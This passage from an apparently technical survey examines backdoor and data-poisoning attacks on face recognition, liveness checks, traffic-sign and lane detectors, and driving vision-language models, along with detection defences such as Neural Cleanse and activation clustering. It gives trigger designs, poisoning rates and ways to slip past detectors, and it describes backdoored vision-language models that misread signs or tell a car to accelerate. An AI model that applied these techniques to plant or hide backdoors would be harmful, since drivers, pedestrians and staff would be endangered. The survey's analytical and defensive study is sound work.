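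Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) then showed in *SoK* that poisoned pictures alone can be enough. They mislabelled 5% of a large training set, and the attack succeeded at or close to 100% of the time on five extractor designs, which still performed normally on clean faces. The two results probably differ because Voth and colleagues trained their fixed-list networks on at most 100 people, while this training set had thousands. Training on only a few people does little to make an extractor learn features that separate strangers.

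On one of the designs, Le Roux and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate step by step. The attack still succeeded at least 99.5% of the time at a rate of 0.05%, but only 0.4% to 4.2% of the time at 0.01%. They trained on batches of 1,024 pictures, so a poisoned picture appeared in about every second batch at 0.05% and in about one batch in ten at 0.01%. They suspect that the network forgot the trigger between poisoned batches. The way poisoned pictures are spread over the training can therefore matter as well as their number.

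### A master key for every user

A trigger that matched every enrolled user would make the accomplice unnecessary. The "master key" backdoor, published in 2021, was meant to match all users, including those who enrolled after the attack. It achieved a high success rate with 1% of the training data poisoned, but the attacked model was a Siamese network, which takes two photographs and predicts whether they show the same person. If such a network learns the comparison itself, poisoning can train it to output "same" whenever the trigger is present.

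Le Roux and colleagues tested the idea on modern feature extractors, whose outputs are compared using a fixed distance metric. The success rate never exceeded 15.2%, and the highest rates came from networks that had not trained properly.

Geometry suggests why. Many systems measure the angle between two embeddings, and the embeddings of different people tend to be nearly perpendicular. Let $e_1, \dots, e_n$ be the stored embeddings of $n$ people, exactly perpendicular to each other, and let $c$ be the embedding that the trigger produces. Then

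$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos^2(c, e_i) \le 1.$$

If people's face embeddings were exactly perpendicular, the squared cosines between the trigger's embedding and theirs would sum to at most 1. If a match needs a cosine of at least 0.5, each match contributes at least 0.25 to this sum, so the trigger could match at most four people, however many the company employs. Real embeddings are not exactly perpendicular, so the limit is looser in practice, but one embedding still cannot be close to everyone's.

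### Through the whole pipeline

Most earlier studies attacked one network in isolation. Le Roux and colleagues assembled 20 complete pipelines and planted one backdoor at a time, in the detector, the liveness check or the extractor. They multiplied the success rates of the steps to get the share of attacks that survive all of them. For a small patch on the face and a backdoored extractor, for example, this share is $0.990 \times 0.205 \times 0.978 \approx 0.198$.

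The table covers one of the pipelines. A match means the system treated two different people with the same trigger as one person. The liveness check tests used printed or replayed faces, and the other tests used live faces.

| Backdoored part | Trigger | Face found | Judged live | Matched | Survived all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Extractor | Faint wave pattern over the face | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
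| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | Small patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Detector, misplaced eyes and mouth | Small square | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| None | Computed face mask | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

In the detector attack, the trigger makes the detector mark the eyes and mouth as if the face were tilted by 30 degrees. The aligner then distorts the face, and an extractor without a backdoor extracts similar features from the distorted faces of different people.

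Le Roux and colleagues conclude that one backdoored network is enough to compromise an entire system. The table supports this best for the wave pattern, which software spreads over the whole face and nobody could wear. The triggers that resemble real objects survived in 1.2% to 52.5% of cases. The mask in the last row, from *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024), requires no access to training, only an insider who enrols while wearing it. It did slightly better than the small patch did with a backdoored extractor. This weakens the case for treating backdoors as the main danger, although a computed mask is much more conspicuous than a small patch.

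The low rates at the liveness check may understate how well a real object would work as a trigger, because Le Roux and colleagues pasted these triggers into the image files, and a pasted patch could look like a sign of a fake.

The researchers also tried a real object, a beige sticky note, as the trigger. They backdoored an extractor with cut-out photographs of the note and tested it on ten people who held the note up to a camera. About 70% of the attacks succeeded at every step when both photographs came from the same day. Only about 20% did when the photographs came from different days, and the researchers attributed the drop to changes in lighting and other conditions. The attack also failed if a hand covered two sides of the note or squeezed it so that the light fell unevenly.

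The 20% figure is more relevant, since an insider would normally enrol on one day and the attacker would arrive on another. That rate is still high for a door that allows repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed with probability $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$. However, attempts in the same bad light will tend to fail together, and many systems lock after a few failures.

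A printed trigger for a backdoored detector did better. It made the detector detect a pattern on paper as a face, and more than 95% of the attacks survived when the insider and the attacker both used this pattern. The insider would have to enrol a piece of paper as his face, so the result mainly concerns systems in which no human looks at the enrolled pictures.

### What a liveness check changes

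A working liveness check stops the simplest kind of impersonation, holding up a photograph of the employee. However, the check is itself an ordinary classifier with two classes, "live" and "fake", so an attacker can use the fixed-class backdoor with "live" as the target class, without any of the complications above. When tested in isolation, the backdoored liveness checks of Le Roux and colleagues accepted between 99.9% and 100% of fake faces that carried the trigger.

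This may be the more serious threat to an employee who is not involved in the attack. Her photograph already resembles her stored embedding, so the attacker needs neither a backdoor in the extractor nor an accomplice. The trigger only has to get the photograph past the liveness check without preventing the match. Le Roux and colleagues did not measure this combination. In the pipeline above, the glasses got 86.6% of the fakes through the check, but editing glasses over the eyes might also stop the photograph from matching her record.

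*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes a backdoor attack that hides features of a fake face in training pictures of live faces, without changes that a person would notice. A detector trained on these pictures then accepts certain fakes as live.

Le Roux and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple liveness checks because they had no access to the industry's private data and methods. A device that measures depth as well as colour would reject a photograph because it is flat, regardless of the poisoned classifier's output. In their tests, an additional check of picture quality accepted 70% to 90% of the faces with triggers.

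### Guards and second factors

A guard who sees only a green light adds no protection against impersonation. If the screen also shows the stored photograph, the guard can notice that the visitor has a different face. This works against both the fixed-class attack and the insider attack, but it depends on how attentive the guard is at a busy entrance.

A person supervising enrolment is probably more useful. She can ask the new user to take off the sunglasses or put away the sticky note, which prevents the insider attack because the system then has no stored picture of the trigger to match. She could still miss a trigger that looks like part of someone's normal appearance, such as ordinary glasses.

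A badge or PIN turns identification into verification by specifying which record the system should check. An attacker impersonating an unsuspecting employee must then also steal her badge, but in an insider attack, an accomplice can lend his badge and reveal his PIN. Although the accomplice could enter himself, the backdoor lets any number of people use his access while he is elsewhere with an alibi.

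### Which deployments remain exposed

*From Detection to Correction* (2025) lists phones, smart home hubs and Australia's airport SmartGates among the current uses of face recognition. A phone compares the face with its owner's record, so an attacker would need the phone itself. At a passport gate, the traveller presents a document, and officers are usually nearby. Impersonation looks easier at an unattended door where the system searches all staff records, or in an online service that lets people enrol from home, where nobody sees what they are wearing.

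These attacks all assume that the attacker can tamper with training. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* calls this far from feasible, because attackers often don't know which system they face. That objection is strong for an outsider targeting one particular building, but weaker for a dishonest supplier whose extractor is used in many buildings, especially since the all-to-one attack doesn't require the supplier to know who will enrol. A buyer could search the finished network for triggers, as *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) proposes. A later section covers such methods.

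Surveillance cameras lack most of these protections. Passers-by present no badge, and a guard may look only at people the system flags. Hiding from a watchlist is also easier than impersonation, because the trigger only has to move a wanted man's embedding further than $r$ from his own record. A backdoor that sends every wearer to $c$ can hide him without an accomplice. A scarf or mask can also hide a face, but the backdoor lets him leave his face uncovered and blend in.

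An attacker trying to evade recognition needs the trigger to work almost every time, because a single match can give him away. If the trigger worked in 90% of frames, and the frames were independent, his chance of getting through 20 frames undetected would be only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$. Neighbouring frames look alike, so his real chances would be better. Le Roux and colleagues did not study evasion, so their survival rates do not measure how often it would succeed in a full pipeline.

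## Traffic signs and self-driving systems

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 fit a windscreen camera that reads traffic signs. Some of these systems only display the sign to the driver, while others also let the car react to it. If a backdoor made a system of the second kind misread a stop sign, the car could fail to stop. Gu and colleagues gave this example in *BadNets* (2017).

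### The stop sign with the Post-it note

Gu and colleagues trained a network on 8,612 pictures to recognise stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on a real sign. They used software to paste the trigger onto the bottom of the sign in copies of the training pictures and scale it to the sign's size. They did not tilt the trigger to match signs seen from the side, because the dataset contained no information about angles.

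In the main attack, every poisoned picture showed a stop sign and had the label "speed limit". The researchers trained one network for each trigger. The first four rows of the table give accuracy on signs without a sticker, and the last row gives the share of stop signs with the sticker that the network classified as speed limit signs.

| | No backdoor | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
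| Stop signs | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Warning signs | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy hardly changed with the yellow square and flower triggers, and fell by 2.9 points with the bomb. The loss was concentrated in the target class, speed-limit signs, where the bomb network scored 12 points lower than the network without a backdoor. A customer who checked each class separately would therefore have had reason to suspect a problem.

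This attack was not input-agnostic. Only stop signs carried the trigger sticker in training, and Gu and colleagues reported its success only on them. The sticker may well have made the network classify warning signs as speed limits too, since no training picture showed a warning sign with the sticker and its correct label, and the source-specific face trigger described earlier also worked on other people.

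In a second attack, the researchers put the yellow square on signs of all three classes and gave each a random wrong label. The backdoored network then classified only 1.3% of signs with the sticker correctly. The network without a backdoor classified 82.0% of such signs correctly, so covering part of the sign explains little of the drop. The Swedish-sign test described earlier used this trigger, which worked on every class but had no fixed target.

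BadNets also tested its main attack on a real stop sign. With an ordinary yellow Post-it note stuck to the sign, the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a real sticker can work, but one photograph isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

### What a backdoor can do to a detector

Gu and colleagues sometimes call their network a sign classifier, but it was an object detector, of a design called Faster R-CNN. A classifier outputs one class for the whole picture. A street scene can contain several signs as well as cars and pedestrians, so a detector outputs a list,

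$$f(x) = \{(b_1, y_1, s_1), \dots, (b_M, y_M, s_M)\},$$

where $b_j$ is a rectangle around an object, $y_j$ is its class and $s_j$ is the detector's confidence. Faster R-CNN first proposes rectangles that might contain a sign and then classifies each one, with "not a traffic sign" as a possible answer. To judge a detection, researchers compare its rectangle $b$ with the true rectangle $b^*$ using their intersection over union,

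$$\mathrm{IoU}(b, b^*) = \frac{\text{area of } b \cap b^*}{\text{area of } b \cup b^*},$$

and often require a value of at least 0.5.

A backdoor in a detector can relabel the object that carries the trigger, hide it, or make the detector report an object that does not exist. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) points out that hiding is a special case of relabelling in which the target class is "no object". An input-agnostic backdoor relabels or hides any object that carries the trigger, whatever its class.

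An attack's success is harder to measure on a detector than on a classifier because a detector can draw two rectangles around the same sign, labelling one "speed limit" and the other "stop". Under the usual success rate, this counts as a success because the target class appears, even though the car has also detected the stop sign. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also report the true detection rate, the share of triggered objects whose correct class the detector still finds.

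Some earlier studies evaluated hiding attacks using mean average precision, an overall score for how completely and accurately a detector finds objects. Dunnett and colleagues found that one such attack often made the detector draw extra rectangles near the objects it was supposed to miss. These lowered the score without hiding anything.

They also retested a clean-label hiding attack from 2023. It places triggers in the empty background of training pictures, so that the detector learns to associate them with the absence of an object. When the trigger was scaled to the size of the object, the attack hid only 32% to 38% of objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

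### Edited triggers on real signs

Pasting triggers into training pictures is far quicker than photographing thousands of signs with stickers, but it helps the attacker only if the detector also responds to real stickers. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) criticised earlier attacks on detectors for improving results only in the digital world. *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (2024), by Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, found that traffic-sign backdoors trained on synthetic triggers carried over poorly to real ones.

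The Morphing attack adds pictures of physical triggers to the training scenes. *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset* provides demonstrations on real signs. In some, a detector classifies stop, keep-left and T-junction signs with the trigger as 110 km/h signs. In others, it fails to detect stop, give-way and 80 km/h signs. The misclassification is input-agnostic, at least across the signs shown, because the detector assigns signs of several classes to the same wrong class.

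Dunnett and colleagues trained four kinds of detector on street pictures with a blue square edited onto some of the signs, then tested them on that study's photographs of signs with a real blue square. The table compares plain poisoning, which changes only the pictures and their annotations, with the team's method, BadDet+. "True label kept" is the true detection rate.

| Detector | Plain: relabelled | Plain: true label kept | BadDet+: relabelled | BadDet+: true label kept | Plain: hidden | BadDet+: hidden |
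|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 79.8% | 81.2% | 85.2% | 44.4% | 14.5% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1% | 99.0% | 89.8% | 26.8% | 0.5% | 62.0% |
| DINO | 79.8% | 22.2% | 81.5% | 18.5% | 70.3% | 85.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1% | 21.8% | 67.7% | 30.9% | 35.5% | 65.6% |

By the usual measure, plain relabelling carried over fairly well to real signs, succeeding on 80% to 94% of them, compared with 93% to 97% of signs with an edited trigger. Morphing reached only 42% to 77% in the same test. But with plain relabelling, two of the four detectors nearly always gave the correct label as well as the false one.

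Attacks that hid signs carried over much less well from edited triggers to real ones. On FCOS, plain poisoning hid 59% of signs with an edited trigger but only 15% of those with a real one. On Faster R-CNN, it hid few signs with either kind of trigger.

BadDet+ adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the detector confidently gives a triggered object its true class. The penalty made hiding objects far more effective on all four detectors, although the success rate still fell from 93–98% with triggers edited into pictures to 60–85% with real ones. It also improved relabelling on three detectors, but did worse than plain poisoning on YOLOv5. Adding the penalty requires control of the training, which a labeller or photographer does not have. Without it, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced double detections even when the researchers poisoned every eligible picture.

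These results seem to contradict the face experiments of Wenger and colleagues, in which networks trained on pasted-in sunglasses responded to real ones almost as well as to edited ones. Part of the difference is in how the studies defined success. A face classifier gives only one name, so a false name always replaces the right one, whereas a detector can output both the false label and the right one. The triggers also differed greatly in size. The photographed sunglasses covered a large part of a face that filled the picture, while the blue square measured about a tenth of the sign's shorter side, which is only a few pixels on a distant sign. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

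### Ink, clothing and mugs

*FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used fluorescent ink that is transparent until ultraviolet light makes it glow red. The attacker paints a small heart on the sign in this ink and later shines an ultraviolet lamp at it. Yuan and colleagues trained separate backdoors that made a model miss the sign, misread it as a stop sign, or detect a stop sign on a blank board. The misreading backdoor is input-agnostic because every poisoned sign was labelled "stop", whatever its original class.

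The researchers took 104 photographs of real signs with the glowing heart, with the camera and the lamp both 5 metres from the sign. The attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of the photographs with two detectors, YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN. On clean pictures, the detectors' mean average precision fell by only 0.14% on average. The main results do not include a test of a model without the backdoor on signs with the glowing heart, the kind of control that Gu and colleagues ran for their sticker.

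Five metres is also very close for a car, which covers that distance in 0.36 seconds at 50 km/h. The success rate dropped sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. The main test was lit at 1,000 lux, roughly the level of an overcast day. Direct sunlight is many times brighter.

Clothing has worked as a trigger in longer tests. Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, describe a backdoor that makes a detector miss anyone wearing a particular T-shirt. They tested four detectors on 19 real videos with about 11,800 frames and report that the attack worked despite changes in movement, distance, angle, lighting and the folds of the cloth. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) presents a dataset of about the same size with both T-shirts and hats. The T-shirt attack did better than the edited squares on signs, possibly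 because its training data included many photographs of the real garment.

*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) used an arrangement of ordinary objects, a person under an umbrella, as the trigger instead of a special object. The arrangement appeared in 1,779 (1.5%) of COCO's 118,287 training images. The attacks changed only the annotations, as a dishonest labeller could, either relabelling the person as a stop sign or deleting the person's annotation. On nine real videos with 17,100 frames, the attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time when the pose was steady and more than 95% when it changed.

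This backdoor is source-specific because it affects people near umbrellas but not other objects near them. Ordinary umbrellas would also trigger it whenever it rains. The test pictures contain so few umbrellas that the errors would barely lower the average accuracy, but people would soon notice a car that fails to detect pedestrians in the rain, probably after it had hurt someone.

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor attack to work wherever the trigger appears in the picture. In one version, a mug makes the detector label every object in view as a person. When they trained a detector with a patch that was always in the top left corner, the patch succeeded 85% of the time in that corner but only 4% on average across the whole picture. When they instead used photographs of a mug taken from several angles and pasted in at different sizes and positions, the attack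 succeeded 85% of the time in the corner and 83% across the whole picture.

Liu and colleagues tested their attack, which they call practical, only on pictures with the mug pasted in by software. Given the results on real signs, a real mug would probably do worse. They also had to poison 30% of the training pictures for relabelling and 70% for hiding, and the attack assumes a malicious provider who controls the whole training process.

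### Lane markings and driving models that use language

A lane detector outputs the positions of the lines that a car should stay between, rather than a class, so the attacker wants the trigger to shift or bend the detected lines. Han, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, carried out the first physical backdoor attack on lane detection. They used traffic cones as the trigger and tested the attack on large datasets and real vehicles. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, found that existing attacks had limited effect when the viewpoint, weather or light changed. Their trigger is a set of shapeless spots that look like mud on the road or the lens, and it raised the success rate by about 25% on average over the other attacks they tested. But cones and mud are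 both common on roads, so a carmaker that tested the system at roadworks or on a dirty road would probably discover the backdoor before selling the car.

Some experimental systems pass the camera picture to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text and writes an answer, such as an instruction to slow down. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) considers a car whose model comes from a malicious supplier. Whenever a football is in the street, the model tells the car to accelerate, although children may be close behind the ball. Testing would probably reveal this particular backdoor, because a ball rolling into the road is one of the first hazards that anyone would test.

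Yuan and colleagues later tested their glowing heart on two general-purpose models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They asked each model what the sign was and what the vehicle should do. The attacks succeeded on 94% to 100% of the photographs. For instance, the model wrote that the car should stop immediately. The models only answered questions about still photographs, so the test does not show whether a vehicle would have followed the advice.

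### From one wrong label to the car's behaviour

A car's camera records a sign many times as the car approaches. At 50 km/h, the car covers the last 40 metres in about 2.9 seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records about 86 frames in that time. Tracking software links the detections of the same sign across frames, so one misclassified frame need not change what the car does.

Wang and colleagues found that the commercial systems they examined commonly store a detected sign's type and position until the car has passed it. They call this spatial memorisation. Ordinary tracking typically drops an object in less than three seconds. The longer memory has opposite effects on attacks that hide a sign and attacks that invent one.

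Suppose there are $n$ moments at which the car could detect the sign and store it, and that an attack works at each of them with probability $p$. If the moments were independent, the chances of success for the whole approach would be

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{invent}} = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

An attack only has to work once to make a driving system detect a nonexistent stop sign, but it has to work every time to hide a real one, because the system stores a sign in memory after a single correct detection. BadDet+ hid 60% to 85% of real signs in single photographs. At those rates, an attack would hide a sign at all of ten independent moments only 0.6% to 20% of the time. Successive frames look alike, so the real rates would be higher, but still well below the published ones.

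Wang and colleagues rescored published hiding attacks to account for this memory. Some attacks that had success rates of about 50% to 90% then succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even when the attacker knew the model.

Relabelling a stop sign as a speed limit is difficult because the attacker must make the detector report a false sign and also miss the real one. With BadDet+ on the DINO detector, the correct label still appeared in 18.5% of photographs. At that rate, if results at ten moments were independent, the car would store the stop sign at least once with a probability of $1 - 0.815^{10} \approx 87\%$. It would then have both a stop sign and a speed limit stored at the same place, and its behaviour would depend on how its software resolves the conflict.

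Distance also makes the attack harder, because a sticker is smaller than the sign it is on, and the sign may be legible to a camera before the sticker is visible. Yuan and colleagues argue that the failure of their ink beyond 20 metres doesn't matter, because a car decides what to do only once it is close enough to recognise the sign. With spatial memorisation, this argument fails if the car can recognise the sign from farther away, because the sign is then in memory before the trigger takes effect. An invented sign avoids this problem, and a false stop sign on a fast road might make a car brake when the drivers behind don't expect it.

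Some vehicles also compare the camera's output with a map that records signs and speed limits. If the detector missed a stop sign that is on the map, this comparison would reveal the error. But maps go out of date and roadworks change the limits, so the software sometimes has to use the camera's reading instead of the map's. An attack is therefore most likely to succeed on temporary signs.

Radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can't replace the camera for reading a printed speed limit, but they can detect a lorry crossing the junction or a person the camera has missed. To defeat them too, the attacker would need a backdoor in the radar and lidar models or in the model that combines the sensors' outputs. Detectors for thermal cameras can also have backdoors. *Physical Backdoor* (2024) reports triggers that work through their temperature, with success rates of up to 98.21%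 on digital data, and tests in two real-world settings.

In the last step, planning, the car chooses its speed and path. A planner told that a T-junction sign is a "110 km/h" sign should still slow down for the end of the road and for the car in front. Misreading a sign is most dangerous when the sign is the only clue to the danger, such as a stop sign at a junction with a blocked view. The studies of sign-recognition backdoors described here all measured the model's output, so none shows how often a misread sign would lead to a dangerous manoeuvre.

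### Tests on commercial cars

The best evidence on this gap between laboratory and road results concerns adversarial stickers, which fool a model that nobody has tampered with. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's camera system in real driving conditions.

Wang and colleagues later tested stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs on four car models from best-selling brands. They estimate that their tests represent at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for stickers made for one recognition model and tested on another.

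One reason for this failure would not apply to a backdoor. The researchers had to compute their stickers on publicly available models and hope that they would also fool the unknown model in the car, whereas a backdoor is already in the car's own model. But the memory for signs is in the rest of the system, so it would obstruct a backdoor attacker just as much. The two combinations that always worked show that such memory may not protect every car.

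### Removing the sign instead

An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign could simply remove or cover it. This takes minutes, requires no access to training data and also works on human drivers. A backdoor therefore seems to offer little advantage for an attack on a single junction.

Defenders of the research reply that a backdoor is easier to deny than a bag over the sign. Anyone can see the bag, and the next driver may report it. A stop sign with a small sticker still looks like a stop sign to people, and if a car drives past it without stopping, the error looks like a software fault. But the backdoor works only if the camera captures the trigger, so any saved video contains it. An investigator could run the video through the model again with the sticker covered and check whether the model now detects the stop sign. The attack stays hidden only if the car saves no video or nobody suspects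 the sticker.

The attacker may also want to choose when the backdoor is active. A Post-it note on a sign affects every passing car that uses the poisoned model until someone removes it, while the fluorescent heart works only when the lamp is on. Yuan and colleagues consider their method harder to trace than a laser, whose visible beam points back to its source. However, their lamp worked best within 5 metres of the sign, so the attacker has to hide it by the roadside or fly it there on a drone, as they suggest. They chose a heart partly because it resembles common graffiti, which makes the lit trigger less suspicious. But a heart painted in ordinary red could set off the backdoor by accident and reveal it.

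The strongest argument for taking backdoors seriously is that a carmaker installs the same model in a whole fleet, so one successful poisoning could affect every car of that make. The attacker would still have to put a sticker on each sign, which is about as much work as covering the sign. A backdoor gives the attacker a greater advantage if the trigger can move, for example on the back of the attacker's own car. In a large fleet, a common trigger is also more likely to activate the backdoor by accident, and once the manufacturer has found the backdoor, it can replace the model in every car with an update.

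A vandal is therefore unlikely to use a backdoor. A more plausible attacker is a supplier or insider who already has access to the model and wants a crash to look like a malfunction. The comparison with sabotage works better for signs than for people, because a sign can be covered with a bag or removed with a screwdriver, but neither tool can hide a pedestrian from a car as the T-shirt hides its wearer from a detector. The wearer would be the one in danger, so the attacker would have to get somebody else to put the shirt on.

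## Finding and removing a backdoor before deployment

A defender can look for a backdoor in the finished model or in the training images. Someone who downloaded or bought a model usually has only the model and some clean images. Someone who trained the model herself can also search the training set, delete the images that look poisoned and retrain. Neither knows the trigger, so each method below relies on a side effect that a backdoor is likely to have.

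### Searching for the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses the size of the trigger to detect a backdoor. In a network without a backdoor, it takes a large change to get pictures of every class classified as one particular class. In a backdoored network, adding the trigger is enough, and attackers usually keep triggers small. The defender can therefore work out, for each class, the smallest change that makes the network assign all her clean pictures to that class, and check whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others.

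The change consists of a mask $M$ and a pattern $Q$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the pixel stays as it was, and at 1 the pattern replaces it:

$$A(x; M, Q) = (1 - M)\,x + M\,Q,$$

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. For a class $c$ and a set $X$ of clean pictures, the search solves

$$\min_{M,\,Q}\ \sum_{x \in X} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(A(x; M, Q)),\, c\big) + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 .$$

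The first term is small when the network assigns the changed pictures to $c$. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it roughly counts the replaced pixels. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and the program adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures end up in $c$. The search resembles training, except that the parameters $\Theta$ stay fixed and the program adjusts the mask and pattern.

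Repeating this for every class gives a list of mask sizes $a_c$. Let $\tilde a$ be their median, and let MAD, the median absolute deviation, be the median of the distances $|a_c - \tilde a|$. Each class then gets an anomaly index

$$I_c = \frac{|a_c - \tilde a|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}},$$

and the defender flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Medians suit this purpose because one very small mask barely moves them.

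Suppose the median mask has 90 pixels and the MAD is 20. A class whose mask has 12 pixels has an index of $78 / 29.7 \approx 2.6$, so the defender flags it. The defender would not flag a class with a 40-pixel mask, whose index is about 1.7, even if that mask were the smallest.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and the matching networks without a backdoor were below 2. In four of the six, the rule flagged only the true target class. In a network that recognised 1,283 people, the rule also flagged 23 people who were not targets.

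The reconstructed trigger activates the backdoor, but it may not look like the attacker's. In the digit network, the search found a mask of 12 pixels in the same corner as the attacker's 16-pixel square. In a larger face network, it found a mask of about 311 pixels in a different part of the picture from the attacker's 3,481-pixel square.

The search took 14.6 seconds per class on the network that recognizes 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping most searches early and finishing only those for suspicious classes cut the total to 1.3 hours.

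### Why the trigger has to be input-agnostic

The search looks for a single mask and pattern that work on pictures of every class. If the attacker planted an input-agnostic trigger covering $|T|$ pixels, that trigger is itself one solution, so the smallest mask for the target class cannot be larger:

$$a_t \le |T| .$$

A source-specific trigger gives no such bound. If the flag works on only 50 of 170 people, a mask that reproduces it won't change how the model classifies pictures of the other 120. The search must find another change that works on them, so the mask may grow as large as the one an ordinary class needs.

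A defender can instead run a separate search for every pair of source and target classes. Wang and colleagues used this method to find a backdoor that affected one pair in a digit classifier. Ten digits give only 90 pairs, but a classifier that recognizes 1,283 people has about 1.6 million, and searching them all at 14.6 seconds each would take around 278 days on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues suggest that grouping the classes could greatly reduce the computation, but they left the evaluation to later work.

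A large trigger can also escape detection. On traffic-sign pictures 32 pixels wide, the outlier rule stopped working once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% for digits. It was 39% for the network that recognizes 1,283 people, because a mask for an ordinary class is larger when there are more classes to override. An attacker can also evade the rule by planting many backdoors at once. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own triggers, small masks were no longer unusual enough for the rule to flag, although each search still recovered the right trigger.

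Neural Cleanse can miss backdoors triggered by objects that people wear. Wenger and colleagues ran it on the face recognition networks from their seven-object study, leaving out the earrings. It flagged 60% of the networks triggered by dot stickers, 30% of those triggered by white tape, 10% of those triggered by sunglasses, and none of those triggered by the bandana or either tattoo. Three of the six researchers had also worked on Neural Cleanse, so they probably ran it correctly.

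The method may have missed the bandana because it covers much of the face. Size can't explain why it missed the tattoos, which were about as small as the earrings. Another possible reason is that the search keeps its mask in one place in the picture, whereas a tattoo moves with the face. A small patch that lands on the cheek in one photograph may land on the hair in the next, so the search may need a larger patch to change how the model classifies both.

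### Grouping the training pictures

A defender who has the training set can look for the poisoned pictures directly. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) compares how the network processes pictures that share a label. If the target class contains both genuine photographs of the target and mislabelled photographs of Ben wearing a flag, the network gives both groups the same label, but it detects the target's face in the first group and Ben's face together with a flag in the second.

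The method uses the network's activations, the numbers that its neurons produce while it processes a picture. It has four steps:

1. Train the network on all the pictures, including any poisoned ones.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the class scores, for every training picture.
3. For each class, compress these activations to about ten numbers per picture and split the pictures into two groups of similar ones.
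4. Decide whether one of the two groups is poisoned.

The procedure splits every class in two, whether or not it contains poison, so the last step is to check whether either group is poisoned. One test compares the groups' sizes, since a clean class tends to split fairly evenly, while a small share of poison forms a small group. Another measures how clearly the two groups separate. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspicious group and have it classify the pictures left out. If it assigns most of them to a class other than their label, the group is probably poisoned.

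Chen and colleagues correctly classified nearly 100% of the images in a set of handwritten digits as poisoned or clean. They classified every image correctly in a set of American traffic signs, where the trigger was an image of a Post-it note edited onto stop signs. Grouping the digits by their raw pixels instead was only 58.6% accurate, so the method depends on what the network has learned.

On real objects, the method did worse than guessing. Wenger and colleagues report that it caught between 41% and 54% of the poisoned photographs, depending on the object, and wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones. Deleting everything it flagged would have removed a larger share of the clean photographs than of the poisoned ones.

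### Scoring outliers with the spectral method

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also use the network's internal representation of each picture, but they score the pictures instead of grouping them. Let $R(x_i)$ be the list of numbers that represents picture $x_i$ in one of the later layers, and let $\bar R$ be the average over all pictures with the same label. The method finds the direction $v$ in which these representations vary most, and gives each picture the outlier score

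$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R) \cdot v\big)^2 .$$

Each picture's score is its squared distance from the average, measured along $v$. The defender assumes an upper limit on how many pictures in a class could be poisoned, removes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest scores, and retrains from scratch.

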